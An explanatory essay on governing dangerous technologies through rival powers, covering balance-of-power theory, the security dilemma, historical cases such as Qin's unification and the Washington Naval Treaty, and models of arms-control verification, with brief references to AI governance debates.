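# Governing powerful technology through many rival centres of power

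## What it means to govern a technology through rival centres of power

Governing a technology through rival centres of power means relying on several independent holders of power to keep a dangerous technology in check. The holders may be states, companies, branches of one government or bodies of experts. They restrain one another by threatening, bargaining, withholding things that others need or refusing consent. Governments have tried the method on battleships in the 1920s, on nuclear weapons since 1945 and on the materials and machine parts that go into weapons. Lawmakers apply a version of it to companies through competition law, and the writers of many constitutions applied one to government. Most recently, people have proposed it for artificial intelligence (AI). The main alternative is a single authority. In the extreme case, this would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a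 singleton, a world with one decision-making authority at the highest level.

### Power, balance and balancing

A power centre is a state, company or group that can build, use or block a technology without another's permission. Being able to block it is enough, so a country with no weapons industry is a power centre if it has the only mine for a metal needed to make weapons. Polarity is the number of leading powers in a system. A system is unipolar if it has one leading power, bipolar if it has two and multipolar if it has three or more.

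Suppose three neighbouring states, A, B and C, have 40, 35 and 25 units of military strength and, as a crude simplification, that these units can be added together. The system is multipolar. It is also in a balance of power, meaning that no state can dominate the rest, because if A attacks, B and C can combine their 60 units against its 40. Engineers in A then invent a missile that can reach either neighbour within minutes and that nobody can shoot down. If the missile is worth another 30 units, A has 70 against a combined 60, and the balance is lost without any fighting.

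B and C can respond by balancing, which means doing anything that prevents domination, whether by arming themselves or by allying against the strongest power. An alliance alone is not enough here, since their combined 60 units are still fewer than A's 70. But if B also builds the missile, it has 65 units, and with C's 25 the two have 90 against A.

People use "balance of power" to mean a distribution of power, a policy, and the good they expect of either, which causes some confusion. The historians Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, think the phrase's most important obscurity is that it "blends the descriptive and the normative". The distribution is a fact, such as A, B and C standing at 40, 35 and 25, and it may be nobody's doing. The policy is an action, such as B's decision to build the missile, which B may take out of fear or envy and which may fail. Governance through rivals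 has a purpose. Someone wants the distribution, or encourages the action, in order to prevent the harm the missile could do. We can ask whether the arrangement works only if we know its purpose.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume traced this purpose to the Greek historian Polybius in his 1752 essay *Of the Balance of Power*. Polybius praised King Hiero of Syracuse for sending help to Carthage although Hiero was an ally of Rome. Hiero reasoned that if Carthage fell, nothing would be left to restrain the Romans, and Polybius agreed that nobody should ever allow so much force to fall "into one hand". Hume was less sure that the Greek cities acted with this purpose. They constantly changed sides to oppose whoever was strongest, but perhaps out of "jealous emulation" rather than policy. He thought the effects were similar in either case.

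Hume's own essay gives some grounds for doubting that last point. He complained that Britain had begun its wars with France justly but continued them out of obstinacy and passion, and that it could have had the 1697 peace of Ryswick in 1692. A state that seeks a balance has a reason to stop once it reaches one, which a state acting from rivalry lacks. This difference matters for a technology that grows more dangerous as states accumulate it.

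### Anarchy and the security dilemma

If A, B and C were provinces of one country, a court could order all of them to scrap the missile and have police enforce the order. There is no such court for states. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements. In this sense, even states at peace live in anarchy.

Anarchy can produce an arms build-up that nobody wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate will all eat well, but any of them may run off after a rabbit and spoil the hunt for the others. Translated into weapons, each state likes best that all abstain. Next best is to be armed while the others are not, then for everyone to arm, and worst of all is to go without while another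 state arms. Give these outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and let p be the probability, in B's eyes, that both of its neighbours will abstain. Then

- abstaining is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to B, and
- building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p).

Abstaining is the better choice for B only if p, the chance that both its neighbours abstain, is greater than one half. If B judges the two separately, it must think each is more than about 71 per cent likely to abstain. So B may build a weapon it would rather did not exist because it thinks each neighbour is only 65 per cent likely to abstain.

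Real officials have reasoned this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but would be no worse off otherwise. The memorandum favoured building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

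The security dilemma makes matters worse. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Germany built a navy too, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would open Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct, because the German ships were an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that German trade and colonies had always been at their mercy. Similarly, B may want its missile only to restrain A, but the missile can reach C just as easily.

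The problem remains even when states have good intentions. Jervis observes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that a state may be certain its neighbour means no harm today and still have to consider what the neighbour may want later. The state also cannot credibly promise how it will itself behave in the future.

The dilemma is more severe when a state has more to lose by trusting wrongly, and Jervis regards this as the strongest influence on it. Suppose that a state without the missile would be conquered if a neighbour built it, and score that outcome at −5 instead of 1. B should now abstain only if p exceeds seven eighths, which requires each neighbour to look about 94 per cent reliable. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every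 side and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' affairs. Members therefore need to trust each other much less under an arrangement that lets them survive a betrayal.

### Three dangers

A dangerous technology can do harm in three ways, and rival centres of power protect against some better than others. The first is domination, in which whoever holds the technology uses it to rule over everyone else. A can do this without firing a missile if B and C give in to its threats. The second is deliberate destruction, such as firing the missile at a city. An otherwise weak actor can do this if it has a missile and is willing to use it. The third is accidents and side effects that nobody intends, such as a launch after a false alarm.

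This division differs slightly from the usual one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, note that analysts tend to sort risks into misuse and accidents, and argue that this leaves out harm that arises when a technology changes everyone's situation. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped bring on a war that many of them regarded as defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Such harm belongs with accidents here because nobody intends it either, though better engineering would not have prevented it.

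Dividing power protects against domination almost by definition. If no holder outweighs the rest, none can dictate to them, whether or not the holders are wise or kind. But a balance among countries does not protect citizens from domination within their own country, for example if the general in charge of its missiles decides to rule it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if the United States won a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, its advantage over other states would also upset its internal checks and balances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that nearly all power ends up with one country, one company or even one person, and warns that automated armed forces could make coups more likely.

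Dividing control can, however, increase the risk of deliberate destruction. Suppose that any state with the missile has a 1 per cent chance of firing it in a given year. With a single holder the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and with three independent holders it is just under 3 per cent. Division reduces the risk only if fear of retaliation makes each of the three less than about a third as likely to fire as a lone holder would be. That is plausible for governments, which have cities to lose and might behave worse with nobody to fear, but much less plausible for a small group with no territory. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the extreme form of this worry. It holds that some invention may prove so destructive and so easy to make that civilisation could not survive its spread under anything like present institutions.

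Fear of retaliation does not prevent accidents in the way it can deter attacks. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a study from the American defence think tank CNAS, says that deterrence "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". It adds that new military technology nearly always spreads soon after its invention, and that the later holders probably have lower safety standards than the United States. Other countries might say the same of the Americans, but whoever is right, every additional holder brings more equipment that can fail and more ways for one side's systems to react to another's.

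Rivalry can also make each holder more careless. The political scientist Robert Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, expects that security dilemmas may lead states to field autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, before testing them properly. Companies face similar pressures. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking, fearing that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A government can correct such incentives among companies with regulation and liability law, but no one has the authority to do so among states.

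None of this proves that a single holder would be safer. It would have less reason to hurry, but nobody outside it would have the standing to point out its mistakes. The literature on AI is similarly uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both racing and the spread of powerful systems as factors that make catastrophe more likely, partly because a pause in development is harder to coordinate when more actors can continue the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on whether people can hold those in control to account and contest their decisions.

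### Seven arrangements

"Dividing power" can mean quite different things in practice. The table shows the main arrangements and what the three states would do about the missile under each.

| Arrangement | Who checks whom | By what means | What A, B and C do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Weaker states check the strongest | Arming and pooling their forces | B builds the missile and signs a defence pact with C |
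| Negotiated limits | Each party checks the others | A treaty ceiling, with inspection | All three agree to have no missiles and open their factories to one another's inspectors |
| Deterrence | Each holder checks the other holders | The threat of retaliation | A and B each hide enough missiles to strike back after an attack; B promises to retaliate for C |
| Supplier club | Makers of key parts check would-be buyers | Refusing to export | A and B, the only makers of the guidance system, agree not to sell it to C |
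| Divided control within a state | Branches of one government check each other | Consent, budgets and courts | In A, a launch takes two officials, and parliament votes on the missile's funding every year |
| Competition among companies | Rival firms check one another, and a competition authority checks them all | Customers who can go elsewhere, and antitrust law | A's government buys from two missile makers, so that neither can dictate terms to it |
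| Overlapping authorities | Regulators and expert bodies check developers and one another | Licences, technical standards and publicity | A safety board, an engineers' association and a joint airspace commission each set rules for test flights |

These arrangements guard against different dangers, and some interfere with others. The coalition stops A from dominating its neighbours but leaves two states with the missile instead of one. The supplier club holds the number at two but leaves C weaker. C had a quarter of all military strength before the missile and has under a sixth once A and B both own it. C therefore has a strong reason to break the club, unless someone makes it safe to go without the missile. Trager proposes a similar safeguard for autonomous weapons. He expects some powerful states to insist on having them, so he would authorise a small number of holders, who would have an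 interest in stopping the spread and would offer security guarantees to states that abstain. In the example, A and B would keep their missiles and police the trade in parts, while C would give up its programme in return for a promise of protection. C may doubt that promise, because under anarchy no authority above the states can enforce it.

Other measures deal only with accidents, without changing the balance. Trager recalls that during the Cold War the United States developed a lock that prevents the unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon, and shared the technology with the Soviet Union. A could likewise give B the design of its launch locks. A would be no weaker against B, and would have less to fear from a mistake there.

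A treaty that abolished the missile would remove all three dangers at once, provided that inspectors could detect cheating. But A would be hard to persuade to sign. Trager thinks arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit the power of strong states. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons came more easily because some strong states considered those weapons less effective than others they had. While A alone has the missile, it would lose 30 units and its dominance over both neighbours by accepting a ban. Once B has built one too, A has already lost that dominance and its own cities are within range, so it would lose far less from a ban. But by then there are two arsenals to dismantle, and many more people know how to build the missile.

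## Coalitions against the strongest state, and whether two powers are safer than many

To form a coalition against the strongest state, other states only have to see that it is in their own interest. They don't need inspectors, a court or any liking for one another. In 1979 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz turned this idea into a theory whose premises can be disputed one at a time.

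### The argument, premise by premise

*Reckless States and Realism*, an essay on Waltz's theory, finds two assumptions at the bottom of it: states are the main actors and live in anarchy, and their main motive is to survive. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No authority above states will rescue the victim of an attack.
2. Every state wants at least to survive, whatever else it may want.
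3. A state much stronger than the others could destroy them, and they cannot be sure that it will never want to.
4. So the others arm themselves, or ally, against the strongest.
5. Their efforts deter or defeat it, and no state comes to dominate the rest.

Waltz's argument does not require states to be greedy. Earlier writers such as Hans Morgenthau traced the struggle for power partly to a human lust for it. Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, treats power as a means to security. He thinks a state can have too much of it as well as too little, because great strength may lead others to arm and combine against it, while weakness may invite an attack. A balance can also form without any state wanting one. Waltz compares states with firms, which a market pushes into similar conduct despite their internal differences. If he is right, it does not matter whether Hume's Greek cities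 opposed the strongest from policy or from jealousy.

Steps 4 and 5 need separate evidence. States may try hard to balance against the strongest state and still lose, and a balance of power may survive for an unrelated reason, such as the would-be conqueror running out of money.

### Joining the winner, leaving it to others, and following an ally to war

In the earlier example of three neighbours, A has 70 units of strength, B has 65 and C has 25. According to the theory, C sides with B against A. But C has two other options and may prefer either one.

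C can join A, which scholars call bandwagoning. Together they would have 95 units against B's 65 and could divide B's territory, but C would then face a larger A alone. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, count joining the stronger side as bandwagoning even when a state's motive is an old quarrel with its neighbour. They would expect it mainly from states too weak for their help to make a difference. C's 25 units are enough to decide which side is stronger, but a frightened government may overlook this.

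C can also leave B to counter A, which is called buck-passing. B needs only six more units to outmatch A by itself, and if B finds them, C becomes safer without contributing anything. Protection from a would-be conqueror is what economists call a collective good, because it also benefits states that did nothing to provide it. States far from the danger are the most tempted to pass the buck. If several of them do so at once, help comes late or not at all.

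Close alliances reduce both temptations, but they can drag their members into one another's wars. Waltz's example is 1914. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia could not accept a German victory over France. Any member could commit its partners to war without being able to control them. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) finds the same pattern in Greece before the Peloponnesian War. Athens could not let the navy of its friend Corcyra fall into Corinth's hands, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth. A quarrel between Corcyra and Corinth therefore became a war between Athens and Sparta, although statesmen on both sides had tried to arbitrate.

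In both cases the members had balanced in line with the theory, and their alliances drew them into war. It seems hard to write a promise that avoids this, because terms that let C stay out of B's quarrels probably also let C stay out when A attacks.

### The evidence from outside modern Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European history cannot show that it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore examines other systems. The eight case studies in its companion book, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

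For each system, the contributors asked whether several powers had persisted or one had come to dominate. The outcomes alone would have been enough to reject the theory. But states might have tried to balance and failed through bad luck, so the contributors also looked for the conduct described in step 4, such as alliances, rearmament and the copying of the leading state's methods.

Wohlforth and colleagues found no general tendency towards balance. Kaufman and colleagues write that in the case studies one state came to dominate "over and over again". The editors suggest several reasons besides buck-passing. Governments often cannot tell which of several rising states is the real danger, and opposing an old hegemon (a dominant state) may clear the way for a new one. Copying a stronger rival's institutions means taking power from people at home who will resist. An empire that learns to administer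 what it conquers also grows stronger with each conquest.

A defender of Waltz can object that the editors class a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, so Rome qualifies although the Parthian Empire remained independent. Under a stricter rule, fewer systems would count as hegemonies. The defender can also point out that Rome fell in the end, and that Waltz claimed only that a disrupted balance "will be restored in one way or another". But that claim is very hard to test because it sets no date. Even if Rome's fall counts as a restoration, it came centuries too late to protect the Greek cities that Rome had absorbed.

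Other scholars have drawn similar conclusions. Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and thought that at most a weak version of the theory could be saved. His own summary, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), explains that such a version separates Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about the system as a whole. In the terms used here, it keeps something like step 4 and gives up step 5. *Reckless States and Realism* concludes that the theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it has worked, which would make the five steps advice that states can fail to follow.

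### How Qin conquered its rivals

China is an awkward case for the theory because its states behaved much as Waltz would expect for three centuries, yet one of them, Qin, ruled them all by 221 BCE. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares these states, from 656 to 221 BCE, with those of Europe from 1495 to 1815. An alliance led by Qi checked the ambitious Chu in 656. Jin then held Chu to a stalemate, Qi defeated a later bid for dominance by Wei, and an alliance crushed Qi in 284.

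Qin was weak and had lost valuable land to Wei when it began to reform in 356 BC. Officials chosen for merit replaced the nobility, and the administration reached down to individual households. The government gave land to all registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Qin borrowed most of these measures from its rivals, especially Wei, but applied them more thoroughly than they had. In the three centuries up to 357, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. From 356 to 221, it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of them.

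Qin's rivals responded to those 51 wars with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat Qin, but not decisively. The six rivals also fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars. Some of this fighting came from greed for a neighbour's land, but some came from an understandable mistake about which state was the main threat. Until about 288, Qi was stronger than Qin and looked more dangerous, and Qin helped turn the others against it. When Qi collapsed in 284, Qin became the clear threat, but by then most of the others were too damaged to do much about it.

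Qin also worked hard to divide its enemies. In 312 it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu accepted but received only six. It attacked Qin in a rage and lost heavily, and Qi did not help. In 279 Zhao, later the last state able to resist Qin, agreed to keep the peace while Qin invaded Chu. Qin attacked Zhao in 262. In 247 an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

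By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states combined could no longer match it. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived during the system's last decades, wrote that states which kept rescuing their doomed neighbours only wore themselves out. Qin's advantage gives his argument some support. Qin conquered the six one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

Steps 1 to 3 of Waltz's argument were all true of these states, and they wanted to survive as much as any. But they could not agree on whom to fear until it was too late for a coalition to win. They had about seventy years to notice the effects of Qin's reforms. The opponents of a state with a new weapon might have much less time.

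Hui thinks Europe escaped a similar fate largely because its would-be conquerors were inefficient. The kings of France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries and raised quick cash by borrowing on ruinous terms and selling public offices, which left them poorer later. Neither could conquer the other. Revolutionary France ended many of these practices, and Napoleon came close to conquering Europe. But allies supplied half of the 600,000 men he led against Russia in 1812, and Britain had the money to encourage allies to desert. Qin had raised the same number against Chu from its own subjects, although France alone, with some 25 million people, may have had more people than all the Chinese states together.

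The sociologist Dingxin Zhao disputes Hui's contrast, arguing that the early Chinese states also took measures that weakened them. Hui answers that Zhao's own account, which stresses how early those states centralised, confirms hers. Either way, the survival of many states in Europe is weak evidence that balancing works, because although balancing helped, the bankruptcy of would-be conquerors also did a good deal to preserve those states.

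### Managed balance, and who paid for it

After defeating Napoleon, the coalition tried to keep the balance of power by consultation. Under the Concert of Europe, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia, joined by France in 1818, met to settle disputes that might otherwise have led to war between them. This requires more of states than Waltz's argument does, because each has to give up gains that would alarm the others before they combine to stop it.

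Belgium shows how it could work. The Belgians revolted against the Dutch king in 1830, and in 1831 their congress offered the throne to a son of the French king. Britain would not accept a French prince, and the French king declined on his son's behalf. The five powers agreed that Belgium should be independent and neutral, confirmed this by treaty in 1839, and avoided a war among themselves.

The Concert worked less well when its members disagreed about what they were preventing. Austria claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' affairs, which Jervis traced to its exposed position. In 1820 this claim became a joint doctrine when Austria, Russia and Prussia asserted a right to suppress revolutions abroad. Britain refused to support it. Hui dates the Concert's decay from the 1820s. The decay was at least uneven, since the Belgian settlement came later, but in 1854 Britain and France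 went to war with Russia in the Crimea. The powers had begun with a shared memory of the damage the Napoleonic Wars had done to them, and no institution could replace that memory when it faded.

Great powers can also keep a balance among themselves by taking from a weaker state. Kaufman and colleagues mention compensation, in which one power's gain entitles the others to an equivalent. Suppose three powers have 30 units each and a weaker state between them has nine. If one power takes all nine, it has 39 and the others have reason to be alarmed. If each takes three, they all have 33 and their relative positions are unchanged.

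Something close to this happened to Poland. Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers took Polish land. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory in the partition of 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three divided what was left. Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

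The partitions of Poland succeeded by the standard of step 5, since no state came to dominate and the three powers did not fight one another over the territory. Anyone who proposes to govern a technology by balance should therefore ask whom the balance is meant to keep safe. C, with its 25 units, is much closer to Poland's position than to Prussia's.

### Two powers or many

If balancing is unreliable, the number of powers may matter more than their diplomacy. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that systems with more powers have less war. They defined stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, that no nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that no large-scale war occurs.

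Deutsch and Singer gave two reasons why many powers might be safer than two. First, n powers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair can cooperate as well as quarrel. When there are many pairs, a state's opponent on one issue is likely to be its ally on another, which makes hatred harder to sustain. Second, a power that watches its n − 1 rivals equally can give each only 1/(n − 1) of its attention, and Deutsch and Singer supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum share before it will move towards armed conflict. Among eight equally attentive powers, each rival would get about 14 per cent, so no pair could reach a minimum of 20 per cent.

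The last two columns of the table are a separate check on this argument. They set the expected number of wars between two powers at 1 and show how the total changes under two assumptions.

| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Wars, if a pair's risk falls in step with attention | Wars, if it falls with the square of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
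| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 |

If halving attention halves the risk of war within each pair, eight powers have four times as many wars as two, because the number of pairs grows faster than the attention given to each one shrinks. If war needs close attention from both sides, so that halving attention quarters the risk, eight powers have slightly more than half as many wars as two. Deutsch and Singer's conclusion therefore depends on how steeply the risk falls as attention falls, which cannot be worked out from the arithmetic. It also depends on states dividing their attention equally, which a state with one frightening neighbour is unlikely to do.

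Deutsch and Singer expected even systems of many powers to destroy themselves in the long run. Their notes cite the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They thought a tight two-power system was even less stable. A move towards more powers might give humanity some time, they wrote, if the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed. These two aims conflict, since a state may seek nuclear weapons in order to count as a power. France tested its first in 1960 and China in 1964. Deutsch and Singer also say in a note that their argument leaves out any radical change in the effectiveness of weapons, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to apply it to a new weapon.

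Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts about attention. When there are many powers, each can hope that another will deal with a threat, and an aggressor can hope, as Hitler did, that its opponents will never unite. When there are only two, both know who the danger is and who must face it. Neville Chamberlain could call the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938 a quarrel among people of whom the British knew nothing, but President Truman could not say the same about Korea in 1950, because any Soviet gain there looked like an American loss. Strength is also easier to judge between two powers. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), a later essay by Waltz, points out that uncertainty about who is stronger multiplies with the number of states, and that nobody can be sure how firmly a coalition will hold.

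When two powers dominate, each can also restrain its own allies. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, they presented the United States with a fait accompli, much as Austria-Hungary had done to Germany in 1914. The United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could risk losing their support because they needed its protection far more than it needed theirs.

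Waltz admitted that two powers tend to overreact to each other. He thought this a lesser evil than the miscalculation he expected among many powers, because at worst it costs money for unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to some limited wars. That ranking is reasonable if war between great powers is the only thing to fear, but less so given that the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions. Unnecessary arms are also dangerous in themselves when the technology can do harm by accident.

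### What the statistics can show

In 1970, *International Subsystems* noted that scholars had left these hypotheses largely unexamined. It also described a compromise by Richard Rosecrance, who hoped to combine the better features of a world with two powers and a world with several. He expected many crises with two powers, and more conflicts but fewer arms races with several.

Wayman later argued that the two sides were partly talking about different things. One can count the states strong enough to defend themselves without allies, or the hostile camps that states have formed. Europe in the Second World War had several great powers in two camps. In the early 1950s there were two superpowers in two camps, and by the early 1970s there were still two superpowers but the camps had loosened.

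Wayman then measured both, using the Correlates of War project's records of wars among the major powers from 1816 to 1965. Singer had founded the project. In both centuries, the wars that broke out were smaller when power was concentrated in few hands, which favours Waltz. In the twentieth century, division into two camps went with more war, which favours Deutsch and Singer, but that relationship seems not to have held in the nineteenth. On this evidence, the safest arrangement would be two self-sufficient powers whose followers are free to disagree with them.

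The evidence is thin, however. These are correlations over a century and a half in which much else changed, and only the last twenty years had two superpowers. Wayman could use earlier decades because the concentration of power varies in every period, but we can learn little from a century with five or six great powers about what happens when there are two. The twenty quiet years could also be luck. If wars between great powers broke out on average once in thirty years, twenty years would pass without one about half the time, and forty-five years, roughly the length of the Cold War, more than one time in five.

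No one can separate the effect of having two superpowers from the effect of nuclear weapons, which appeared at the same time and could also explain the peace. Waltz relied on both. A pair of dominant powers without nuclear weapons would help, and the obvious candidates are Athens and Sparta, which fought a long and ruinous war. Wayman classifies their world as one of many powers because each depended on its allies. If it is classified as a world of two powers instead, the best-known case from before the nuclear age counts against Waltz.

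## Negotiated limits on weapons and the problem of inspection

States that balance against a rival usually end up with more weapons, but they can also agree with the rival to stop building, even if they remain rivals. If three navies each scrap a third of their battleships, all three save money and their relative strength stays the same. But each needs a way to check that the others have done it. This checking is called verification, and its methods range from reading newspapers to sending inspectors into another country's missile factories.

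### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships, three years after a war that many voters blamed partly on an arms race. In *The Washington Naval Treaty*, Somogyi and Blanton (2022) regard money as the main reason to stop. France and Italy had war damage to repair, the American economy was in recession, and Britain worried about racing the United States and Japan, which had suffered much less from the war. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the other naval powers to Washington. He opened the conference by listing 66 American, British and Japanese capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), some afloat and some half built, and proposing that the three countries scrap them all.

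Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. They agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit their total tonnage.

| Power | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

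The three largest navies stood in the ratio 5:5:3. Somogyi and Blanton give round figures of 500,000 and 300,000 tons for capital ships, close to what the American and Japanese navies kept at first.

Japan's share was the hardest point to settle. Its naval staff wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, not 60. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew that the Japanese government would accept 60 if he held out. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific. This promise greatly helped Japan. Its 315,000 tons would exceed the American tonnage in the Pacific whenever more than two-fifths of the American fleet was in another ocean, and American ships that crossed the Pacific would have no fortified base near Japan. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio.

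The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it needed none, because battleships are enormous and take years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies could not tell whether a ship was a few hundred tons too heavy, but the Admiralty thought small excesses did not matter and nobody could hide a large one.

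### Cruisers, carriers and Japan's exit

The treaty limited the size of cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, so naval competition shifted to cruisers. Navies built them right up to the size limit, and a few Italian and Japanese ones went well over it. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, designers aimed for the most powerful ship that would escape the rules for capital ships.

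The treaty also helped the aircraft carrier. Each navy had unfinished hulls that it would otherwise have to scrap and had used little of its carrier allowance, and the treaty let it convert two of the hulls into carriers. The United States built the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way. Japan built the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Somogyi and Blanton credit these clauses with a significant part in the later rise of the carrier, which replaced the battleships that admirals had thought decisive and the treaty had limited.

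A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to extend limits to smaller warships and failed. France and Italy refused to come, and Britain, the United States and Japan could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. At London in 1930, the three countries set ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's ceiling was about 70 per cent of the American one for these classes combined, and equal to it for submarines.

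The treaties were probably responsible for most of the restraint in capital ships, because their ceilings were below the size of the existing fleets, and the fleets came down to them and stayed there. The case is weaker for smaller ships. The British and American navies remained well under their London ceilings until about 1934, and governments short of money might have done the same without a treaty. Hall nevertheless thinks that the two countries were on the brink of a cruiser race in 1929 and that the London treaty averted it. He also credits the treaty system with an outcome nobody had planned, in which Britain gave up its naval supremacy to the United States, under the name of "parity", with very little friction.

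The London treaty caused a constitutional crisis in Japan. Extreme nationalists, strengthened by the economic depression, joined the navy in opposing it, and one of them shot the prime minister in November 1930. Japan invaded Manchuria the following year. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a further treaty in 1936, but it set no ceilings on total tonnage, and Hall considers it little more than rules of conduct for the arms race that followed. In May 1936 the Japanese government denied rumours of a giant battleship, although its designers had been working since 1934 on the *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons.

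Japan left the naval system openly, by the procedure in the treaty, because its leaders no longer wanted limits. Secret cheating did not end the system, and inspection could not have changed what Japan's leaders wanted. Hall attributes the breakdown to gaps in coverage. The system left out some weapons and some countries, such as Germany and the Soviet Union, and competition that began outside the limits spread back to the members.

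### What an inspector may see

Arms control is rare, although it could save rivals money without changing their relative positions. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect. They argue that inspection may also show the rival too much. An inspector who walks through a base to confirm that it holds no missiles also learns where the guards stand and how thick the walls are.

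They turn this into a model with two states. In terms of the earlier example, A wants to be sure that B is not building the missile. Let

- k be the cost to B of a month's secret work;
- λ be the chance that a month's work succeeds;
- G be what B gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished;
- S be the value that the deal saves, by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, which is also the most that A can offer B for keeping it; and
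- τ be the chance that A detects a month's work that has not yet succeeded.

If we ignore the discounting of future gains, B keeps the deal when

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

The right-hand side is the expected profit from a month of cheating. The left-hand side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses the reward if A detects the programme, or if the programme succeeds, because then everyone can see the missile.

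Suppose a month's work on the missile lowers B's payoff by half a point and has a 5 per cent chance of success. The missile is worth 60 points to B, and the deal saves 10. B's expected gain from a month of cheating is 0.05 × 60 − 0.5 = 2.5 points, and A needs only about a 21 per cent chance each month of catching B to deter it. If the missile is worth 120 points, A needs about a 53 per cent chance. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance of detection the transparency requirement.

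The security requirement sets a maximum on inspection. As B opens up, A learns more that would be useful in a war, until at some point A would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. Suppose this happens once inspections are thorough enough to catch B cheating 40 per cent of the time. Then the two states can make a deal over the 60-point missile, with a chance of detection anywhere between 21 and 40 per cent. They cannot make one over the 120-point missile, although both would be better off with a deal.

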